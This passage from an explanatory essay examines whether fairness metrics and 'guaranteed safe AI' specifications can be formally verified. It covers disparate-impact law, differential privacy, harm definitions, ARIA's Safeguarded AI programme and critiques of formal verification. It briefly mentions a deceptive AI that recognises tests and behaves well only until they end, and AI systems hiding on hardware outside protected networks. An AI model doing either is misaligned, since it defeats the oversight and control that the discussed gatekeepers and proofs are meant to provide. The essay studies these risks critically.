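Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so an agency can't delete it. Knappenberger reports that the Justice Department's lawyers instead reinterpreted it in June 2026. They concluded that it covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that the older guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race.

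Other laws still use the disparate-impact test. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act still exposes mortgage lenders to disparate-impact claims and that the CFPB's rule doesn't change state laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. If a bank used the same loan score for mortgages and car loans, federal law would allow a disparate-impact claim over the mortgages but probably not over the car loans.

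This history is a reason not to expect too much of an official metric. An agency can decide which specification applies, which is very useful to a lender that wants to know what is required of it, but that doesn't settle the dispute. The argument over disparate impact is partly about whether a lender should be responsible for a gap it didn't intend, which is close to the argument over whether postcode should count. A rule that had lasted nearly 50 years was gone within about 15 months of the order, and a similarity metric that one administration wrote into a regulation could be removed as quickly.

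The EU's racial equality directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination in a way that sounds more like individual fairness. It means treating someone worse, on grounds of race or ethnic origin, than another person in a comparable situation. Courts decide case by case which situations are comparable, without a numerical measure. The directive also covers indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact.

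The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that build and use these systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. The EU has postponed the rules for such uses until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

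The Act contains something like the relief that Dwork and colleagues hoped for. If a high-risk system conforms to the EU's harmonised technical standards, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. A similarity metric for loans could in principle go into such a standard. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so they seem unlikely to agree soon on how much a postcode should count.

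### Why differential privacy was easier to adopt

A close relative of Dwork and colleagues' condition has had much more practical success. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from statistics computed on a database that includes them. Whoever publishes the statistics adds random noise, so that each database x gives a set of chances for the possible answers. Dwork and colleagues show that this is a special case of their inequality, with databases in place of people. For every possible answer a, the requirement is

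|log(P(Mx = a) / P(My = a))| ≤ ε × n(x, y),

where n(x, y) is the number of records that are in one database but not in the other. (This ε measures how much privacy people can lose, so it is different from the ε that decides who counts as similar.)

If the databases differ only in Erin's record, n is 1, and her record can change the chance of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. If an answer has a 10% chance without her record, its chance with her record is at most 11.1% when ε is 0.1 and 27% when ε is 1.

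Differential privacy's metric counts the records that differ between two databases, so nobody has to decide whether two people are similar, which facts about them are sensitive, or what an attacker already knows. The same metric works for medical records and tax returns, whereas a fairness metric for loans can't be reused for parole decisions.

People disagree a great deal about the remaining choice, the value of ε, but only about how small it should be, because everyone accepts that a smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. If one person wants an ε of 1 and another wants 4, setting ε to 1 always gives the smaller distance, so it satisfies both. With fairness metrics, satisfying two people at once can be far more restrictive than satisfying either alone, as the advisers who cared only about income or only about postcode found.

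Institutions could therefore adopt the definition and keep arguing about the number. Apple and Google have used it to collect statistics from people's devices, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. For the data that states use to draw electoral districts, the Bureau set a total ε of 19.61. At face value, that would let one person's record change the chance of some combination of results by a factor of more than 300 million, although this is the worst case over all the tables together. Some privacy researchers thought the number was far too high. Some users of the data objected that the noise made the figures less accurate, and one of them, the state of Alabama, sued.

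Differential privacy has a specification gap too. If a study shows that smokers are more likely to get cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium whether or not she took part in the study. She may well feel that she has lost some privacy, but the definition permits this because her own record made almost no difference to the result. Someone also has to decide whether one record covers a person or a household, and whether it covers a day of phone use or several years. These choices matter, but they are few, and an outsider can understand each one.

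Attribute-flip fairness is the closest counterpart in fairness, since it needs only a list of protected attributes. This probably helps explain why verifiers check it so often. But it is simple because it leaves out proxies such as postcode, which people disagree about most.

### Proofs that hide the model

A lender can publish the specification without publishing the network. Lenders usually want to keep their networks secret, but then an applicant can't tell whether the network used to refuse them is the one that passed verification. FairProof, a system that Chhavi Yadav and colleagues presented in 2024, addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else.

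The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the network's weights without revealing them. For each applicant, it then computes the decision and a local fairness certificate, along with a proof that both came from the committed network. The applicant can check the proof without seeing the weights. If everyone checks against the same commitment, the lender can't secretly use one network to produce certificates and another to make decisions about customers.

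The specification must be public. If the lender could also hide the metric, it could choose one under which no two applicants count as similar, and the proof would be valid but worthless. Outsiders need to see the metric, the protected attributes, the units of each feature, the thresholds and the range of people the proof covers. Applicants also need to know what the lender recorded about them, because the cryptography can't detect an incorrect income.

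Secrecy is harder to maintain if the lender also certifies under several metrics. Suppose outsiders know that the loan score is a weighted sum of income and postcode affluence with positive weights a and b. The lender reports exact largest differences of 0.425 under the income-only metric and 0.045 when both features count, with ε at 0.05. Then

0.05a + b = 0.425 and 0.05a + 0.05b = 0.045,

and the only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, which is the whole secret formula. Two numbers wouldn't reveal the weights of a large neural network, but they could still show roughly how much it relies on postcode. Critics need to know this to judge whether the lender is fair, and a lender might prefer to keep it secret.

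## What proposals for provably safe AI would have to specify

Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems which drive cars, run power grids or design molecules are safe, and eventually to do the same for systems more capable than people. This is much more ambitious than proving that a system scores similar people similarly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of such proposals, which they call guaranteed safe AI, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing isn't enough, partly because a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends.

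### World model, specification and verifier

In guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The proof may show that violations never happen, or only that their probability stays below some limit.

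One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification is to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, and to accept those useful for health. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each order, the system has to verify that the risk of harmful use is below a cautiously chosen bound.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0, the only assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 2 is a program that learns to generate causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. At Level 3, experts have fully audited the causal models, and at Level 4, someone has proved that they are sound simplifications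 of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

The scale for verifiers runs from Level 0 to Level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised trials to programs that examine a system's internal states to find failures. At Levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and Level 8 also measures how much the search has covered so far. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. It includes ordinary proofs, which set that limit at zero. Level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require at least Level 8.

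An error in the world model can undo any of these guarantees. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most p at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety with a probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1% and n is 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%. People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a range of possible human behaviour and proving safety for all of it.

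### Where the safety specification comes from

The grades for specifications are as follows.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of people judge whether the system is safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts |
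| 5 | Written by AI in separate parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties that are hard to formalise |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want in any context |

Engineers already write specifications for narrow systems, such as a requirement that a robot avoid collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid that need, but it would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues also call harm a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases.

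A proposal could instead specify something that usually accompanies harm and is easier to measure. But a system that optimises hard for this substitute may find situations where the two don't occur together, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Another approach is to learn the specification from data about what people want, as researchers tried to do with the similarity metrics described in earlier sections. Here too, even unlimited data rarely determine a single answer. A learned specification is also usually hard to interpret, so people can't easily check what the proof guarantees.

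A deliberately cautious specification might require a system to have no incentive to influence the outside world, which would be safe but would rule out many useful systems. Another proposal treats the AI and a person as partners who share a goal that only the person knows, so the AI has to learn the goal from the person's behaviour and feedback. Any proof that such a system benefits the person depends on assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences.

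Finally, AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidate specifications lead to different verdicts. This resembles showing a panel the counterexamples to a fairness specification. It could make disagreements easier to find, but people would still have to resolve them.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI brings in values by requiring the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine these criteria. They mention using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, but mainly because a good one is hard to write. The definition doesn't say who should deliberate or what happens if they can't agree.

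### Limits built into machines

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building safety checks into hardware. Under what they call a provable contract, a device such as a drone or a computer chip acts only after secure hardware has verified a proof that the action complies with a formal specification. No one would need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

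One proposal for provably safe AI gives the example of a terrorist group that wants to use AI to design and release a virus. The design software would produce only designs proven safe for humans. Data centres would run only certified AI programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones wouldn't operate without their own safety proofs. The attackers would have to get past all of these checks.

Some properties in this story are easier to write down than others. It is easy to state that a synthesiser must not make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. But proving that a new molecule is safe for humans would require a model of the human body and a decision about how much risk of side effects to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with properties that are easy to specify. Their examples include making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials and securing cryptocurrencies,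 private messages and critical infrastructure. They leave requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

They divide the work into finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it and proving that it does. In 2023, they thought the really hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and compare the result to drug approval, where a company must meet standards that society has agreed on. Higher-level contracts could set a voting procedure for changing other contracts, or encode basic human values that all of them must respect. The voting procedure would be fairly easy to formalise, but encoding the values would raise all the problems of a fairness metric on a larger scale.

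### How far the comparison with fairness goes

Most parts of a fairness certificate have a counterpart in guaranteed safe AI.

| Fairness certificate | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|
| Similarity metric | Safety specification |
| Structural causal model | World model |
| ε and δ | Limits on acceptable risk |
| All permitted combinations of features | All situations that the world model covers |

A certificate for the loan score would rate highly on the scales of Dalrymple and colleagues. Its proof would be at Level 10, since anyone can check the arithmetic. Its world model would arguably be at Level 5, because the proof concerns only the lender's scores and stays true whatever happens in the outside world. Its specification would be at Level 3. But these levels measure only how rigorous a guarantee is, so they would be the same for a metric that permits redlining as for one that forbids it.

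The comparison fails in several places. A fairness verifier only compares scores, so it doesn't have to predict whether a borrower will repay the loan or lose a house. Counterfactual fairness uses a causal model, but that model describes how an applicant's record came about before the decision. A world model has to predict what happens afterwards, which is usually much harder. On the other hand, people may find it easier to agree on whether some harms have occurred, such as a bridge collapsing, than on whether two applicants are similar.

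A single counterexample refutes attribute-flip fairness, even if the two people in it are very unlikely ever to apply, whereas a limit on risk allows failures that are improbable enough. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how improbable, and how to weigh a small chance of a disaster against a larger chance of a minor accident.

The biggest difference is that some harms are much less controversial than unfairness. Almost everyone agrees that a DNA synthesiser should not make smallpox for strangers. A login specification may let in a thief with a stolen password, but people will generally agree that this is a gap. However, Dalrymple and colleagues' examples also include household robots that must ensure "no harm comes to humans", and general-purpose assistants may need an equally broad specification.

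### Harm compared with what?

The most widely accepted philosophical account is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They compare a person's actual utility, a number for how well off the person is, with the utility that they would have had if the agent had taken some default action:

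harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

If the counterfactual outcome is uncertain, they take the average over the possibilities.

In their main example, half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer the mild one. If the default is no treatment, the mild treatment harms nobody. The risky one harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have survived without treatment.

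These figures depend on the causal model as well as the default. A perfect clinical trial would show only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive. As with the imagined experiment on postcodes, those results don't settle the counterfactuals, so either treatment's harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no objective based only on actions and their outcomes reliably avoids unnecessary harm when circumstances change. So a specification of harm can't just list bad outcomes, and it faces the same disputes about counterfactuals that make causal fairness hard to certify.

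They applied the formula to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. The dose that maximised the average benefit was 19.3 mg a day. With a heavy penalty on harm it fell to 17.3 mg, and they found that a slightly lower dose could cut harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the benefit. This result is useful to a doctor who accepts the default. But if the default were the usual dose of 19.3 mg, lowering the dose would harm any patient who would have done better on the higher one.

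Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. Halpern is also an author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, which cites this work as a possible basis for specifications. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than the default, when an alternative could have led to a better one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount as

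harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where u is the actual utility, u′ is the utility of the alternative outcome and d is the default. If there are several alternatives, they use the one that gives the largest harm.

Suppose that the actual outcome is worth 0.6.

| Default | Alternative outcome | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The rows with an alternative worth 0.9 have the same person, action and outcomes. A verifier could prove the action harmless with a default of 0.5 and refute this with a default of 0.8, and both results would be correct.

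Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. In the US, where waiters depend on tips, the natural default is that the waiter gets one, so the customer harms the waiter. In much of Europe, the natural default is no tip, so the customer does no harm. They think that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending the patient's life may also be assuming different defaults. They consider it a feature of their definition that it shows where people disagree. But they give no general method for choosing a default, and a verifier needs a single number for it.

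People can also disagree about which alternatives were available. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to react, so the car steers into a fence without alerting its passenger, Bob, who is injured, but less badly than if it had hit the stationary car. If the only options were hitting the fence and doing nothing, the manufacturer can argue that it prevented a worse injury. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both the fence and the other car. Whether he is right depends on his driving, but the manufacturer's model doesn't include the option of alerting him, so no proof based on it would cover his complaint.

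The two groups criticise each other's definitions of harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm by Richens and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes finds harm where there is none, and that it is too hard to compute for models like the one for drug doses. For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues get harm rates of 16% and 20% instead of 0% and 10%, partly because they compare each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment. The 16% matches the share of patients who die after the mild treatment but would have been cured by the risky one, which is four fifths of the 20% who die.

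Later work still relies on a baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI agent expects to cause relative to a baseline decision.

Even people who agree on the harm to each person may disagree about how to add it up. Beckers and colleagues consider two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. They think we would judge the policies very differently if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only poor African Americans. A specification that limited total harm would not distinguish between the policies unless it also included a standard of fairness, which people would have to agree on too.

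### Limiting the probability of harm

In practice, nobody will know exactly which world model is right. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, and his colleagues addressed this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They describe a guardrail that assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works, based on the evidence so far. Before the AI acts, the guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and picks the hypothesis with the highest result. Once the evidence has made the true hypothesis at least as probable as any other, the real chance of harm can't exceed the chance that the chosen hypothesis predicts.

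Suppose one hypothesis has a 95% probability and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a 5% probability and predicts a 20% chance. The average chance of harm is about 1.1%. The guardrail uses the more pessimistic hypothesis, because 5% of 20% is more than 95% of 0.1%. If the highest acceptable risk is 5%, the guardrail blocks the action because 20% is over the limit, although the action would have been allowed under the average.

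This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about facts if the true hypothesis is among those considered. But Bengio and colleagues take the definition of harm as given. If the event in question is an outcome worth 0.6 to a person who could have had 0.9, it counts as harmful with a default of 0.8, and the guardrail blocks the action. With a default of 0.5, the outcome isn't harmful, so every hypothesis predicts no harm and the guardrail allows the action. More evidence about the world would make the probabilities more accurate, but it wouldn't show which default to use.

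### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has been trying to put some of these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme page gives a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and the original aim was to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that would check other AI systems and guarantee their safety in areas such as energy and clinical trials.

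ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. It also dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems, and now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

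Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds another reason for the change. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA does not list the difficulty of specifying values among its reasons. Still, the main demonstrations will now mostly involve properties that few people dispute, so they will provide little evidence about disputed specifications.

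Ammann expects specifications to matter more as AI gets better at producing proofs. If machines can write the code and prove it correct, which Tegmark and Omohundro considered the hard steps, people mainly have to trust the specification and the assumptions behind it. The programme is therefore also developing tools that help people state what they want and find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases.

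Her example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Doing nothing is only one possible baseline, and in some applications it would be a very lenient one. Suppose that 10,000 homes will lose power unless someone intervenes, and an AI controller saves 7,000 of them. Compared with doing nothing, it harms nobody. But if human operators would have saved 2,000 of the remaining 3,000 homes as well, the controller harms those 2,000 households compared with normal practice.

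### How groups could agree on a specification

ARIA set aside £3.4 million, about 6% of the programme's budget, for research on its place in society, including how groups should choose specifications. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA sought ways for representative groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, and bargaining methods for differences that deliberation can't resolve. It also sought ways to elicit societal risk curves, which show how often people would accept accidents of each size. For instance, people might accept an accident with ten deaths once in 1,000 years, but one with 1,000 deaths only once in a million years. ARIA planned a further £1 million for evaluating the programme's effects on society, with a call for proposals around late 2026.

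ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six groups that received money for this research. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on using deliberation to write specifications, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads one on AI that follows the law. Existing law could supply some specifications that a legislature has already approved, though the recent history of disparate impact shows that laws can change quickly.

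Markus Brill's team studies how to combine people's preferences about safety. Its work with other researchers led to *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which develops rules for deciding which options a society should consent to. Each person ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. The result can include any number of options, or none. The rules are meant to exclude an option if too few people accept it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

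Majority approval alone doesn't protect minorities, so Dong and colleagues also let groups veto options. Suppose 100 people consider ten possible specifications for lenders. Eighty accept one that lets lenders use postcode freely, while the other 20 reject it and rank it last. It would pass under majority rule. Under the veto rule that Dong and colleagues favour, 20 opponents can block an option with 80 supporters if they all prefer more than 75% of the options to it. Here they prefer the other nine, which is 90% of the options, so they can block it. An option also needs the approval of at least half of the 100 people.

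The researchers tested the rules on existing data. In one dataset, people had ranked four AI responses to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark responses as unacceptable. For 50 prompts, a simple majority rule accepted at least one response that a minority should have been able to block. A weaker version of the veto rule accepted responses without majority support for 52 prompts. The favoured rule avoided both problems. For 175 prompts, at least one response was acceptable to everyone. This is encouraging, but a response may count as acceptable just because nobody marked it.

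The test closest to choosing a safety specification used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In all 60 trials, everyone accepted at least one of the 100 candidate policies. But the researchers used their own rules to calculate which policies each person would accept, based on that person's choices in earlier dilemmas, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would agree if asked directly.

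The method also assumes that people answer honestly, and it leaves the choice among the accepted options to someone else. Whoever writes the list of options has a lot of influence over which ones are accepted. If a lender added ten specifications that the 20 opponents liked even less than the one they had blocked, the opponents would prefer only nine of the 20 options, or 45%, to the blocked one, and they would lose their veto over it even though nobody had changed their mind.

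## Whether the specification gap defeats provably safe AI

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone could prove that a real machine meets a safety specification, even one produced by a fair vote and accepted by everyone. Some also doubt that a formal statement can capture what people mean by safety. Defenders concede much of this, but think the approach is still worth using on a narrower set of problems.

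### Proofs about the physical world

Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, wouldn't fail because of internal bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

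Critics expect biology to be much harder. They argue that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate the two together, possibly for years of simulated time. In 2022, a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a person would also require an accurate starting point. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

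Defenders answer that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, and that may be enough for the proof. For a virus, they suggest checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone, and this can be shown without simulating a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to get into cells too.

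This is a good reply to the demand for whole-body simulation, although its proponents admit that the full scheme is not yet possible. But the reply replaces "harmless" with "unable to enter human cells", and a virus that can't enter human cells might still destroy a wheat harvest.

Fairness verifiers have long used cautious approximations like this one, with mixed results. Benussi and colleagues' method never misses a violation, but at the largest ε it couldn't certify a useful limit for any network in their main experiments, even though the networks were small and the verifier had access to every weight. A sound model of a hospital could easily be so cautious that nothing would pass verification.

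Defenders would also monitor the system while it runs. If events stopped matching the world model, a simpler backup system would take over. In one such design, the verifier keeps proving that, two steps from now, the backup could still bring the system back to safety, so it never has to prove that the advanced controller is safe in the long run.

Short proofs don't by themselves remove the risk of a wrong model, because that risk builds up over a series of short proofs as it does over one long one. The gain comes from the monitor, if it detects an error while the backup can still help. That seems realistic for an electricity grid, where an operator can disconnect a faulty section, but not for a virus, which nobody can recall once it has spread.

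A small probability of failure may also be too large if someone is trying to cause a failure. If each attempt to get a dangerous order past a DNA synthesiser has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects to the framework itself. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software testing tool with about a million users, and likes formal verification, but thinks guaranteed safe AI has "just moved [the original problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly why each thing would or wouldn't happen.

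Moving a problem into a written specification can be worthwhile if mistakes are easier to find there. Defenders say that a specification lets outsiders inspect and correct the assumptions, and the fairness papers provide some evidence for this. A careful reader can find the misprint in Benussi and colleagues' formula and the gap in Athavale and colleagues' formula for several protected attributes by hand, and can say exactly which pairs of people would lose protection. Finding a similar mistake in a trained network's weights would be much harder. But both mistakes got into published papers, so writing a specification down doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it properly.

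Threat modelling and testing also require choosing a specification. Programs that search for unfair pairs need a definition of an unfair pair, and most use attribute-flip fairness. A tester who changed only the recorded group would have missed the loan score's reliance on postcode, just as the certificate did. The specification gap is therefore a poor reason to prefer testing, though it does raise the worry that people may extend their confidence in a proof's mathematics to its assumptions.

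Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the weights of AI models are intractable to verify, because even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verifiers can usefully handle. The fairness results so far fit this, since the fully certified networks had only a few dozen hidden neurons. But in most versions of guaranteed safe AI, a gatekeeper would check a proof about each action the large model proposed, rather than verify the model itself.

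A lender could also use a gatekeeper and leave the network unverified. The gatekeeper would compare each new applicant's score with those of similar earlier applicants and block the decision if any differed by more than δ. This works for a network of any size and ignores people who could never exist. However, the gatekeeper can end up blocking every possible score. Suppose δ is 0.1 and Erin is similar to two earlier applicants who scored 0.3 and 0.6 but aren't similar to each other. No score for Erin is within 0.1 of both. The gatekeeper also still needs a metric, and it would permit redlining if the metric does.

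One defender goes further and argues that proofs are unavoidable, because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. The theorem guarantees only that a statement has a formal proof from a list of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. Someone first has to write axioms that describe the machine and its surroundings. If the machine is safe only because of a fact that nobody wrote down, such as a wall that happens to be in the way, the axioms don't imply that it is safe.

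### Writing down what people value

Some researchers think human values have no short description, so any formal statement of them would be very long. Long specifications are risky because their parts interact. If a specification lists N concerns and any two can conflict, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs to consider, which is 45 for ten concerns and 4,950 for a hundred.

Programmers can sometimes avoid a complicated specification by proving something about a larger system. A proof about a C program normally relies on a formal description of C, which is long and easy to get wrong. If engineers also verify the compiler, which translates C into machine code, the final theorem can be about the machine code alone. An error in the description of C then either makes the proof fail or does not affect the result.

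It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a fairness metric, because it would require a simpler, later property that everybody accepted as the real goal. Repayment rates can show that a lender predicts badly, but not whether it may use postcodes. Without such a property, an error in the metric doesn't make any later proof fail.

Defenders mostly reply that they would specify the states a system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, rather than human values, and would treat the system's performance as a separate question. They think this approach suits electricity grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because nobody can formally define which sentences are safe. This position is reasonable, but it abandons some of the original ambitions, such as household robots that let no harm come to humans.

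### When a narrow property is enough

Few people would object to attribute-flip fairness as a minimum, but it permits redlining because it ignores proxies for race such as postcode. A narrow safety property can also be weak because it misses close substitutes for what it prohibits. Suppose a DNA synthesiser provably never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. DNA has four letters, so a sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it in one letter and about 4.5 million that differ in two. If the list contains only the original, the machine will still make any of these variants, some of which may be just as dangerous.

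To cover the variants, the specification has to define how close to a pathogen is too close, which again means choosing a similarity metric and an ε. But the question here is mostly factual. Biologists could in principle test whether a variant still causes disease, whereas no experiment can settle whether postcode should count towards a loan.

Defenders have a better version, in which the synthesiser makes only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The proof then has to show only that nobody can make the machine produce anything else. It doesn't need a model of the human body, because the board has already judged which sequences are safe. This is a much smaller claim than promising design software whose products are proven safe for humans. A scientist with a new sequence must also wait for approval, and the board has to consider whether someone could join approved pieces into something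 dangerous. The machine would still be very useful.

The lender could copy the idea by proving that its score depends only on income and repayment history. This is a stronger guarantee than attribute-flip fairness because it excludes postcode and every other proxy outside those two features. But some critics think incomes themselves reflect discrimination and would want income adjusted or removed. The biosafety board loses little by rejecting a doubtful sequence, but a lender that excluded every doubtful feature would have almost nothing left to base its decisions on.

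A narrow property can be enough if it is all people want from a component, as with a lock that opens only for the right key, or if it blocks a step that every route to the harm includes. The second case depends on how widely the safeguard is installed. If 95 out of 100 synthesisers have it, an attacker will use one of the other five. Defenders of provably safe AI acknowledge a similar problem with AI systems that hide on hardware outside the protected network, and expect the period before everything is protected to be the most dangerous.

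It is also easier to prove that a program is protected from outside interference than to prove that it can't harm anything outside itself. A proof can show that no input makes a program reveal its passwords. But an ordinary request from that program might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule that out, the verifier would need a model of the database exact enough to include the bug.

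Some proposals would limit AI to solving stated problems, so that it never acts on its own. Hatfield-Dodds calls this unstable, because anyone can ask such a tool which action is best, pass the answer to a robot and repeat. A gatekeeper could stop a harmful action, but only if the robot has one whose specification covers that action.

### Where verified software goes wrong

Conventional software offers a better test of narrow properties because engineers have been proving them for decades. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a server crashes. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks,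 and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Code linking the verified part to its surroundings | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the 16 bugs came from wrong assumptions about the systems' environment, and only two were in the specifications. For example, the algorithms in Chapar assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from everyone using one of the servers. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, this was an error in the world model.

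Hatfield-Dodds's complaint fits these results quite well, since all the bugs were at the edges of the proof. But moving the bugs there was a large improvement. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. They found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many. The parts of the code where the bugs occurred were typically only a few hundred lines long, and a testing tool the researchers built for those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

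The sample is small, and the study focused on the specifications and source code, so it may have missed errors elsewhere. More recently, someone testing a verified version of the compression library zlib found a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof.

Developers had fixed or confirmed nearly all of the 16 bugs by the time the study appeared. They didn't need a theory of what makes a server good to see that it shouldn't crash when a request arrives in pieces. But if someone reported the weight on postcode as a bug, the lender could reply that the score was working as intended.

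### Proofs written by AI

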